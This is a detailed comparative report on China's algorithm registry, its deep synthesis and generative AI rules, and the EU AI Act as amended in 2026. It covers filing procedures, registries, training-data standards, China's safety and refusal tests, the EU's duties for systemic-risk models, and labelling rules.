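# China's algorithm registry and generative AI rules compared with the EU AI Act

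## What the Chinese and EU rules cover

China and the European Union (EU) both have binding law on artificial intelligence (AI), but they structure it differently. Three sets of Chinese rules took effect in 2022 and 2023: one on recommendation algorithms, one on synthetic media and one on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request). They share a filing system, which requires providers of many online services to submit details of their algorithms to the state. The EU adopted a single law for all sectors, the AI Act, in 2024. It amended the Act in July 2026, before the main safety duties took effect.

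### The Chinese regulator and its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of all three sets of rules and runs the filing system. It grew out of an office that the State Council, China's cabinet, created in 2011 to coordinate the management of online content and news. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, describes the CAC as a merged party and state body. It has a separate name for each role and sits under the Communist Party's Central Committee, formally outside the State Council. Statutes of 2016 and 2021 on cybersecurity, data security and personal information extended its powers well beyond content, and all three sets of AI rules cite those statutes as their legal basis.

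The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued all three sets of Chinese rules jointly with other agencies. It issued the Recommendation Provisions, which cover recommendation algorithms and have been in force since 1 March 2022, with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. In November 2022, the CAC and the same two ministries issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which cover AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio, video and text and took effect on 10 January 2023. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover generative AI services offered to the public and have applied since 15 August 2023. The CAC issued them with the industry, public security, education and science ministries, the planning commission and the broadcasting regulator.

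These texts rank fairly low in China's legal order. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes the Deep Synthesis Provisions as a "departmental rule", the form in which ministries legislate. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, places such rules below national laws and State Council regulations. A ministry may not use a departmental rule to add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. When a subject falls under several departments, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a rule jointly, which helps explain why so many departments signed these texts.

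DigiChina also questions whether CAC rules count as departmental rules, because the CAC is not formally a State Council department. That doubt matters less here because ordinary ministries co-signed the rules. In any case, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) treats the rules as binding within their field and as the main tool of the agencies that enforce them.

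A national AI law would rank higher. One has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, but it was still not in place according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026). The closest existing statute is the Cybersecurity Law, updated in October 2025. The update added language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

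### Vertical and horizontal rules

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. It applies to AI in hospitals, banks, schools and police forces. Its stated aim is to support the internal market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

The usual terms for this difference, "horizontal" and "vertical", come from *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023), by two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A horizontal regime uses one comprehensive law to cover the many effects of AI, while a vertical regime has a separate set of rules for each application or type of AI. The EU leans horizontal and China vertical. For example, the Chinese rules that cover shopping algorithms ban price discrimination, but those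 that cover face-swapping apps don't, because the ban would be irrelevant there.

On their account, each regime combines general and specific elements. The AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves the detail to technical standards bodies, courts and national regulators, who can adapt it to each field. The Chinese rules for separate applications share a common tool, the algorithm registry, which the first set of rules created and the second reused.

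Events since 2023 mostly support this. The Interim Measures, which came six months after the essay, rely on the same registry. The EU's dependence on standards turned out to be a weak point. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research summary last updated in October 2026, the two standards bodies in charge missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared. The EU's approach has also become somewhat more vertical. Under its 2026 amendment, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The EU's machinery law covers AI safety in machines instead, and must offer a consistent level of protection.

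### The Recommendation Provisions

The first set of Chinese rules is broad for a "vertical" regulation. DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), lists five kinds of algorithm that the rules cover when used to provide information to users: those that generate content, those that personalize it, those that rank it, those that filter searches, and those that dispatch work or make decisions. The last category puts delivery and ride-hailing platforms under the same rules as news feeds.

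The first duties concern content. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". They must also feature information that fits mainstream values in the places users see most, such as front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows. If they find unlawful information, they must stop transmitting it, delete it, keep records and report to the authorities. They may not generate fake news, and any service that carries news needs a licence. Article 14 bars them from manipulating rankings or trending lists to influence public opinion.

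A separate chapter covers users' rights. Providers must tell users that they are using an algorithm and publish its basic principles and purpose. They must offer either recommendations that do not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation, which must then stop at once. Users can also choose or delete the tags a platform attaches to them. Where an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must give an explanation.

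Further articles deal with particular groups:

- Sellers may not use a consumer's habits or tendencies to impose unreasonable differences in price or other trading conditions.
- Platforms that dispatch work must protect workers' pay, rest and holidays, and must build their algorithms for order allocation, pay and working time accordingly. The article sets no figure for hours or pay.
- Services for minors may not lead them into online addiction, and services for the elderly must take account of needs such as medical care and travel, and guard against fraud.

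One protection disappeared during drafting. An earlier version barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", and the final text does not.

The penalties are modest and uneven. The authorities can warn a provider that doesn't let users turn off algorithmic recommendations and order it to correct the fault. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. For breaches of the articles on mainstream values, pricing and delivery work, the Provisions set no fine and refer agencies to other laws. The benefit of Article 20 to delivery workers therefore depends largely on labour law and on how willing officials are to use it.

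### The public-opinion test

These duties apply to anyone who uses such an algorithm in an internet service in mainland China. Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must also file the algorithm with the CAC and carry out a security assessment. The Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures use the same test, but none of the three sets of rules defines it. The Deep Synthesis Provisions end with a list of definitions, from "training data" to "immersive scenes", that includes neither term (*Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws).

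An older CAC rule helps define the test. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates a regulation on security assessments. Article 2 lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, streaming and similar services. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinion or can "incite the public to engage in specific activities". The China Media Project read this at the time as covering every service able to affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action. The listed services are plainly places where people talk to one another, so a chatbot that answers one user at a time fits the list poorly, and only the open-ended second part could bring it in.

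Pi and colleagues report that, in practice, the filing duty now extends to all public-facing AI services in China, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users, wherever the developer is based. The registry held 5,822 entries in November 2025, and about three-quarters of the organisations on it had registered only one algorithm, so the duty clearly reaches beyond the giant platforms that the 2018 list brings to mind. The main test seems to be whether a service is open to the public. Systems used only inside an organisation are the main exception. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the Interim Measures exclude internal research and use.

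O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan observed that some Chinese requirements are so loosely worded that they shift power from technology companies to regulators, who can then demand whatever changes they want.

### The AI Act's risk tiers

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risks of using them and bans practices in the highest category. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, in which people are treated unfavourably because of a score based on their behaviour. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

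The Act's main safety duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is by serving as a safety component in a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under listed EU legislation. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second is by having a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applicants' CVs. A system on that list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, but its provider has to document that judgement before putting it on the market. The amendment also narrowed the product route, so a component whose only purpose is convenience, user assistance or better performance does not fulfil a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

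The next tier down covers systems that carry only transparency duties. For instance, the provider of an image generator must mark its output as artificial. All other systems, such as spam filters, have no specific duties under the risk tiers.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini. It sorts these models by capability, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them; the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during negotiations. The GPAI and high-risk rules can both apply to one product. If a company builds a CV-sorting tool on a large language model, the model's developer has the GPAI duties and the company that markets the tool has the high-risk ones.

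### The amended timetable

The AI Act applies in stages, and the 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates of the most important ones. The Official Journal dates this amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), to 8 July 2026. The European Parliament's research summary gives 29 May, but the Journal's footnotes date the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

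| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models, at first without fines for their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement of all rules applicable by then |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; the marking duty for generative systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses |
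| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The EU's high-risk duties are delayed by sixteen months for listed uses and by a year for products. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because standards and national authorities were late. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A comparison made at the end of 2026 is therefore between Chinese rules that have applied for three years or more and a European law whose central part is still a year from applying.

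### What triggers each regime

China places heavier duties on services that can influence public opinion, while the EU bases them on danger to health, safety or fundamental rights, so the same product can rank very differently under the two. A CV-sorting tool that an employer runs in-house is high-risk in the EU, but it would probably not require any filing in China because the public never uses it. A chatbot that writes bedtime stories for anyone who asks must go through filing in China, but in the EU the application itself would normally face only transparency duties.

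Both regimes cover algorithms that manage delivery workers. The EU's high-risk list includes AI for managing workers, and China's Recommendation Provisions protect the people whom platforms dispatch. But an EU provider will have high-risk duties because its system manages workers, whereas a Chinese platform has to file only if its service could also sway or mobilize the public.

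## How services get onto each register

China has three registration procedures. Algorithm filing covers every kind of algorithm in the three sets of rules, from news feeds to chatbots. Generative AI filing is more demanding and applies only to generative AI services, while local registration is a simpler procedure for applications that run on an already filed model. The EU has one database, which covers the uses of AI on its high-risk list and has not yet opened.

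### Algorithm filing

A provider whose service meets the public-opinion test has to file its algorithm through the CAC's online system, which opened on 1 March 2022. According to Pi and colleagues, it submits three kinds of information:

- **Company:** the business licence, a letter of commitment, and identity documents for the legal representative and the employee responsible for the algorithm.
- **Product:** what each function does and how users reach it, the number of monthly active users, the personalization controls and the protections for minors.
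- **Algorithm:** its purpose, data sources, architecture and logic, and a security self-assessment on a CAC template.

The CAC has a separate template for each of seven types of algorithm. A company with a personalized feed has to describe how it keeps content diverse. A delivery platform has to explain how it evaluates its dispatch decisions, but doesn't have to explain its effect on online content. A company that offers generative AI to end users has to cover online content, model security and data security.

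It is less clear how much the CAC learns about training data. Sheehan and Du's *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), based on screenshots in the system's user manual, reported that companies must name every open-source and self-built dataset they used for training and give its source. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter article based on the same manual, describes those fields as optional. Pi and colleagues, who had later documents, count data sources among the core information required. These disclosures do not include source code, and Sheehan and Du concluded that regulators did not get direct access to it.

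Officials check these filings online. Pi and colleagues describe the check as procedural and doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting where ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors and simple wording so that CAC officials could follow them.

The public sees far less than the regulator. The CAC publishes each algorithm's name, category, main purpose and filing number, the company and application behind it, and a short plain-language description from the company. Ordinary users can get filing information from the website, as China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) noted at the launch, but Pi and colleagues found no way to search or filter the entries. The CAC releases them in batches of Word documents, which users have to download and combine themselves.

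The descriptions vary in quality. According to Weibo's entry for its trending-search list, the algorithm adds up search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplies the sum by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could have guessed as much. The entry for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, is more useful. In Pekingnology's translation, it lists the signals the app collects, including location, clicks, searches and purchases, and describes a mechanism that mixes in random content and categories the user seldom watches. But it doesn't show how much weight any signal carries.

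### Filing as permission to launch

On paper, algorithm filing comes after launch. Article 24 of the Recommendation Provisions, in DigiChina's translation, gives a provider ten working days from the start of the service to file. The provider must report any change to the filed information within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service. Under Article 25, the authorities have thirty working days to accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry. The only ground for refusal in that article is incomplete materials.

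In practice, filing often works as permission to launch. Article 24 lets an ordinary recommendation algorithm run for ten working days before filing. But some app stores, acting on regulators' directives, now require a filing number before they list a new app, so a company that depends on those stores has to file before it launches. Pi and colleagues call filing a prerequisite for market access and write that deployment without a filing number is illegal. This overstates the law for ordinary recommendation algorithms but is closer to what companies face.

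Checks before launch have a somewhat stronger legal basis for generative AI. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers that meet the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The CAC's 2018 regulation on security assessments requires providers to submit their report before a new service goes online. But neither text requires providers to get the CAC's approval of a model before launch. That requirement comes from how the CAC runs the generative AI filing.

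The written penalties for not filing are light. Under the Recommendation Provisions, a provider first receives a warning, then faces suspended updates and a fine of at most 100,000 yuan. The same penalties apply for failing to let users turn off recommendations. A provider that filed false materials can lose its filing. The Interim Measures allow the authorities to suspend a generative AI service when other laws provide no penalty. Pi and colleagues list heavier consequences, including blocked launches, forced takedowns and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the individuals responsible. For a large platform, removal from the app stores would cost far more than the maximum fine.

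### Generative AI filing and local registration

For generative AI filing, a provider submits the same information as for algorithm filing, but its self-assessment must also cover data and model security. The provider also submits its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The review is more demanding too. The provider applies through its local CAC office, which consults with the provider repeatedly, both online and offline, and tests the model. The filing is complete only when the national CAC accepts it. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline part of the process. They also found that a 2025 national standard on the safety of generative AI services now serves as the benchmark for passing.

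Local registration is for applications and functions that call a filed model directly, for instance through a programming interface. A small company that builds a tutoring app on a larger company's chatbot model would register this way with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues describe the process as streamlined and mainly record-keeping, with no substantive approval beforehand. This makes sense if the underlying model has already passed the heavier review, but it makes the safety of many applications depend on a review of another company's product. Article 17 of the Interim Measures does not mention local registration, so this procedure, too, is based more on CAC practice than on the text of the rules.

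The CAC publishes lists of filed services and registered applications. It also requires applications already online to tell users which filed or registered service they use, giving the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. For locally registered services, the CAC calls this number 上线编号, roughly "go-live number", which again suggests permission to launch.

### The registry study and the CAC's own count

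Pi and colleagues compared China's registry with the United Kingdom's register of algorithms used by public bodies. They read 17 Chinese and 9 British documents and compared the two systems' aims, legal basis, scope, information requirements, and rules on disclosure and updating. They then analyzed the published entries.

The 5,822 entries of November 2025 came from 3,787 organisations. Generative AI services for end users made up 67.3% of the entries, and generative AI supplied to other businesses as technical support made up another 20%. The early batches in 2022 were small and consisted of recommendation algorithms. Registrations surged from mid-2023, and generative AI accounted for nearly all of the growth. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19.

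Many organisations have only one entry, and the study infers from this that most registrants are small. The inference is weak because the number of filings is a poor guide to a company's size or importance. DeepSeek had only two filings, though its model drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

The study's main finding is that the registry serves regulators more than the public. The gap between what companies submit and what the CAC publishes is strong evidence for this. By contrast, anyone can search the British register's detailed records, but no outside body verifies them. Pi and colleagues add that even entries with little detail are useful in bulk, because they show which companies are active and which kinds of AI are growing. They studied the system's design and could not observe how Chinese officials check submissions day to day.

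The CAC publishes its own figures for the other two procedures, most recently in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on generative AI services filed in September and October. By 31 October 2026, providers had completed generative AI filing for 1,245 services and local registration for 955 applications or functions. Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations were new in those two months. The new filings included three services that run on phones and one designed for human-like interaction.

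Adding these two totals doesn't give the number of models, because one model can support many applications. The 1,245 are services that went through the full review, while the 955 are applications built on filed models.

The generative AI filing figures also don't match the 5,822 entries in the algorithm registry. The registry figure counts algorithms, is almost a year older and includes shopping feeds and delivery platforms. A single chatbot can appear both in the registry and on the generative AI list. Pi and colleagues' percentages imply that the registry had about 3,900 entries for generative AI services in November 2025, three times the number of services that had completed generative AI filing a year later. This is probably partly because the registry's generative AI category also covers synthetic images, voices and video, and because one company can file several algorithms.

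### The EU database

Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers to register themselves and any listed high-risk system before putting it on the market or into service. AI that is high-risk only because it is a safety component in a regulated product does not go into the database. Public authorities must also register their use of a listed system, but private companies do not have to.

The required fields appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. After the amendment they are:

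| Who registers | Main contents of the entry |
|---|---|
| Provider of a listed high-risk system | Contact details; trade name; intended purpose; short description of the data used and operating logic; market status; any outside certificate; member states where it is available; declaration of conformity; instructions for use |
| Provider that judges its listed system not high-risk | Contact details; trade name; intended purpose; the exemption it relies on; market status |
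| Public authority that uses a listed high-risk system | Contact details; link to the provider's entry; summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where required, data protection |

Most of this information will be public. *Article 71*, which covers the database and is published online by the European Commission, requires the information to be easy to navigate and machine-readable. Outsiders should therefore be able to search it in ways the CAC's Word documents don't allow.

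There are three main exceptions. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Those entries also leave out the operating logic, the instructions and the impact assessments. AI that manages critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, goes into national registers. Entries on tests in real-world conditions are open only to the Commission and market surveillance authorities, unless the provider agrees to publish them.

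In the EU, the provider registers a system by filling in a form after completing a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, the provider does the check itself, and registration involves no official review of the system. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database tells providers to have their declaration of conformity and instructions ready. Biometric systems also need a certificate from an outside assessor.

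The possible fines are much larger in the EU than in China. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act's general ceiling for breaches of provider duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two. Member states set the penalties for breaches without a specific ceiling in the Act, and these may include warnings and non-monetary measures.

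The database is not open yet. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported for the news outlet Euractiv that the Commission would set it up only in the second half of 2027. The European Commission already has a site, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, which describes itself as the official database but is labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept".

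Companies probably do not have to register high-risk systems under Article 49 of the AI Act until 2 December 2027, when the rule that makes a listed system high-risk begins to apply. Until then, a provider can hardly declare that its system meets requirements that are not yet in force. However, Henning also noticed a gap in the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the sections of the Act on classifying high-risk systems, on their requirements and on their providers' duties, but not the section that contains Article 49, which could mean that companies have had to register since 2 August 2026 in a database that does not exist. Even after December 2027, the database will fill slowly because systems already on the market are largely exempt.

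### The dispute over exempted systems

If a provider decides that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, the system is exempt from the main duties. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* gives as examples systems that perform a narrow procedural task or refine work a person has already done. The original AI Act required providers to register these systems too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus.

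Industry largely welcomed the idea, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a loophole. In February 2026, 60 signatories, including the digital rights network EDRi, other organisations, public bodies and individuals, asked legislators to reject it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that a provider that wrongly decided its system was not high-risk would leave no public trace of that decision, so regulators would struggle to find it. The signatories also warned that the Act could become a form of self-regulation, and cited the Commission's own estimate that a company would save only about €100 by not registering.

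Parliament and the Council sided with the objectors on the main point and kept the duty in the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its preamble calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But legislators deleted two of the nine fields: the list of member states where the system is available and the short summary of why the provider considers it not high-risk.

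The second deletion matters more because the public will see which exemption a provider relies on but not the provider's reasons. It affects regulators less, since national authorities can still ask for the full written assessment.

### A chatbot and a CV-screening tool

In China, a company that offers the public a general chatbot needs both algorithm filing and generative AI filing if it trained its own model. If the chatbot calls another company's filed model, local registration replaces the generative AI filing. Outsiders can learn who runs the chatbot, what it is for, roughly how it works, which model it uses and the filing number. The authorities keep the training data, security self-assessment, blocked keywords and test questions confidential.

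In the EU, the same chatbot would have no entry in the database, because general conversation is not a listed high-risk use. If it ran on one of the most capable models, that model would appear on a separate list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission must publish. Otherwise, an outsider would have to rely on what the company discloses.

A company's in-house tool for ranking job applicants' CVs would probably have no entry in China's registry, because in-house tools fall outside the filing duty. If the tool runs on a supplier's generative AI, the supplier may have filed its algorithm as technical support, but that entry would not show which employers use it.

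In the EU, the provider of the CV tool will have to register it from December 2027 if the tool is new or significantly changed. An employer that builds the tool for its own use counts as the provider. The provider could hardly claim an exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. The public entry would describe the tool's purpose, the data it uses and its basic logic, and include the instructions for use.

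If a private employer buys the tool, however, only the supplier has to register. A rejected applicant could then use the database to look up how the tool works, but not whether that employer had used it. If the employer were a public authority, the applicant could find its entry, with a summary of its assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights.

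## What developers of generative AI must do

China imposes largely the same duties on the developer of a small public chatbot as on the developer of a leading model. The EU requires documentation and a copyright policy from all developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and adds risk testing only for the most capable ones. The two sets of rules are most similar on training data and labels, and differ most on testing and on what content a model may generate.

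### Training data

Article 7 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures contains the main Chinese rules on training data. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. They need the person's consent or another legal ground to use personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Providers must explain where the data came from and how workers labelled it if inspectors ask.

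A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out the detailed requirements and has applied since 1 November 2025. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. The phrase mainly covers 29 types of content, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, breaches of copyright and invasions of privacy. The developer must check again after collection and filter all the data before training.

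Developers that need data from outside mainland China must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard sets no ratio. Users must be able to stop a service from training on what they type, and a settings menu for this should take no more than four clicks to reach.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that the authorities can enforce the strictest rules, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models.

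Article 53 of the EU's AI Act is narrower than China's rules on training data. The developer of a general-purpose AI model needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 53 does not require training data to be true or accurate. The Act's data quality rules apply only to high-risk systems, and EU data protection law governs personal information.

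The two regimes treat web scraping similarly. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to stay away. The Chinese standard forbids developers from collecting data against these instructions, and companies that accept the copyright chapter of the EU's GPAI Code of Practice commit to following them. But the EU training data summary is public, whereas the CAC keeps Chinese developers' disclosures confidential.

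### China's safety test

The same standard contains the safety test for generative AI filing. It is formally only a recommendation, but its introduction links it to filing and registration. Several companies that have to pass the test, including DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, helped draft the standard.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31, and update it at least once a month.

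| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
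| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, misuse of someone's likeness, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or counselling | 20 |

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the model's answers by hand. They also check answers to at least 1,000 questions with software. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The threshold applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't reach 90% by adding a filter that blocks bad answers.

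A separate test measures refusals. The developer builds one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those drawn from the first bank and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second.

The questions the model should answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't pass by training its model to avoid every question about Chinese politics. The model has to answer most of them, and answers that fall under the first group of risks count against it in the separate content test.

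Only the 90% rate is in the standard's main requirements. The refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix of reference methods, which may give officials some room to vary them. The appendix also recommends a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly. The developer writes its own test questions, which could make the test easier to pass, but the local CAC office also tests the model during filing.

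### The EU's duties for the most capable models

China's 31 risk types do not explicitly mention helping someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control. The EU's rules for GPAI models with "systemic risk" focus mainly on such risks. These are models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

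Article 55 gives these developers four duties:

- **Evaluation:** test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- **Mitigation:** assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- **Incidents:** record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- **Security:** protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

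The GPAI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into concrete steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, developers have to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have to write a framework defining the levels of risk they will accept, send the AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

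Signing the Code is voluntary. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to meet the content of its three chapters in another way. The European Parliament and Council noted in the 2026 amendment that codes of practice, unlike harmonised standards, do not give a presumption of conformity. A developer can still show that it complies by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

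The Chinese test measures a model's answers to questions against a fixed pass mark. The EU evaluation covers what the model could do by itself or enable someone to do, and has no common pass mark. The Chinese test is therefore easier to check, but a model could score well on it and still be very useful to a hacker. The European approach depends more on the developer's judgement of what risk is acceptable, and on whether the AI Office has the expertise to challenge that judgement.

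A Chinese provider must pass the CAC's review before it launches, but a European developer only notifies the Commission and sends it documents, without needing its approval. If the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold, Article 55 does not apply, and the developer only has to document whatever tests it ran.

### Illegal and harmful output

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bars content that incites subversion, undermines national unity, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as obscenity and "fake and harmful information". It also requires steps to prevent discrimination, from choosing training data to running the service.

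Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a company is responsible for its chatbot's replies much as a publisher is for its articles. When the provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them or restrict their access, keep records, and report the users to the authorities.

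Unlike China's rules, the AI Act sets no political values for a model's answers and imposes no general duty to keep output lawful. Other laws cover defamation, hate speech and similar content. A developer of a systemic-risk model may have to address some lawful speech, because harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four risks. That risk concerns large-scale harm rather than individual answers.

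The clearest exception is the ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The ban applies to a company that markets an AI system designed to make the banned material, such as a "nudification" app. It also applies if the company markets a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The preamble lists measures that can count as safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering output and detecting abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce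 its likelihood. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

Recital 14 of the amendment treats the ban as an interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argues that it is justified because it protects other people's rights and is "closely tailored". For intimate images, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people made without consent. Companies whose systems have other purposes need only reasonable and adequate safeguards. An earlier recital also excludes cartoonish images and nudes that depict no identifiable person.

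China's list of risks includes misuse of a person's likeness, so there is some overlap, but it also includes obscenity and pornography, whether or not the image shows a real person. The CAC's text of the Interim Measures contains no comparable argument for limiting restrictions on speech.

### Labels

China's labelling rules began with the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which took effect in January 2023. Providers must add a technical mark to whatever their services generate or edit, and a conspicuous label if the output could confuse or mislead the public, as face swaps, imitated voices and realistic virtual scenes can. Nobody may remove, alter or hide these labels. Providers that let users edit faces or voices must prompt them to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. The Interim Measures apply the labelling rules to generative AI.

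The CAC and three other agencies issued more detailed labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. They distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in a file's metadata, identify the content as AI-generated and name the provider. A provider may omit the explicit label from a file if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

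The measures also cover platforms where people share content. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and tell viewers if a post is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the content, or the platform detects signs that it did, the platform must label the post as possible or suspected AI content.

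In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act divides transparency duties between the provider of an AI system and those who use it professionally. The provider must ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Professional users must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A discreet disclosure is enough for deepfakes in plainly artistic or satirical work. Text needs no disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

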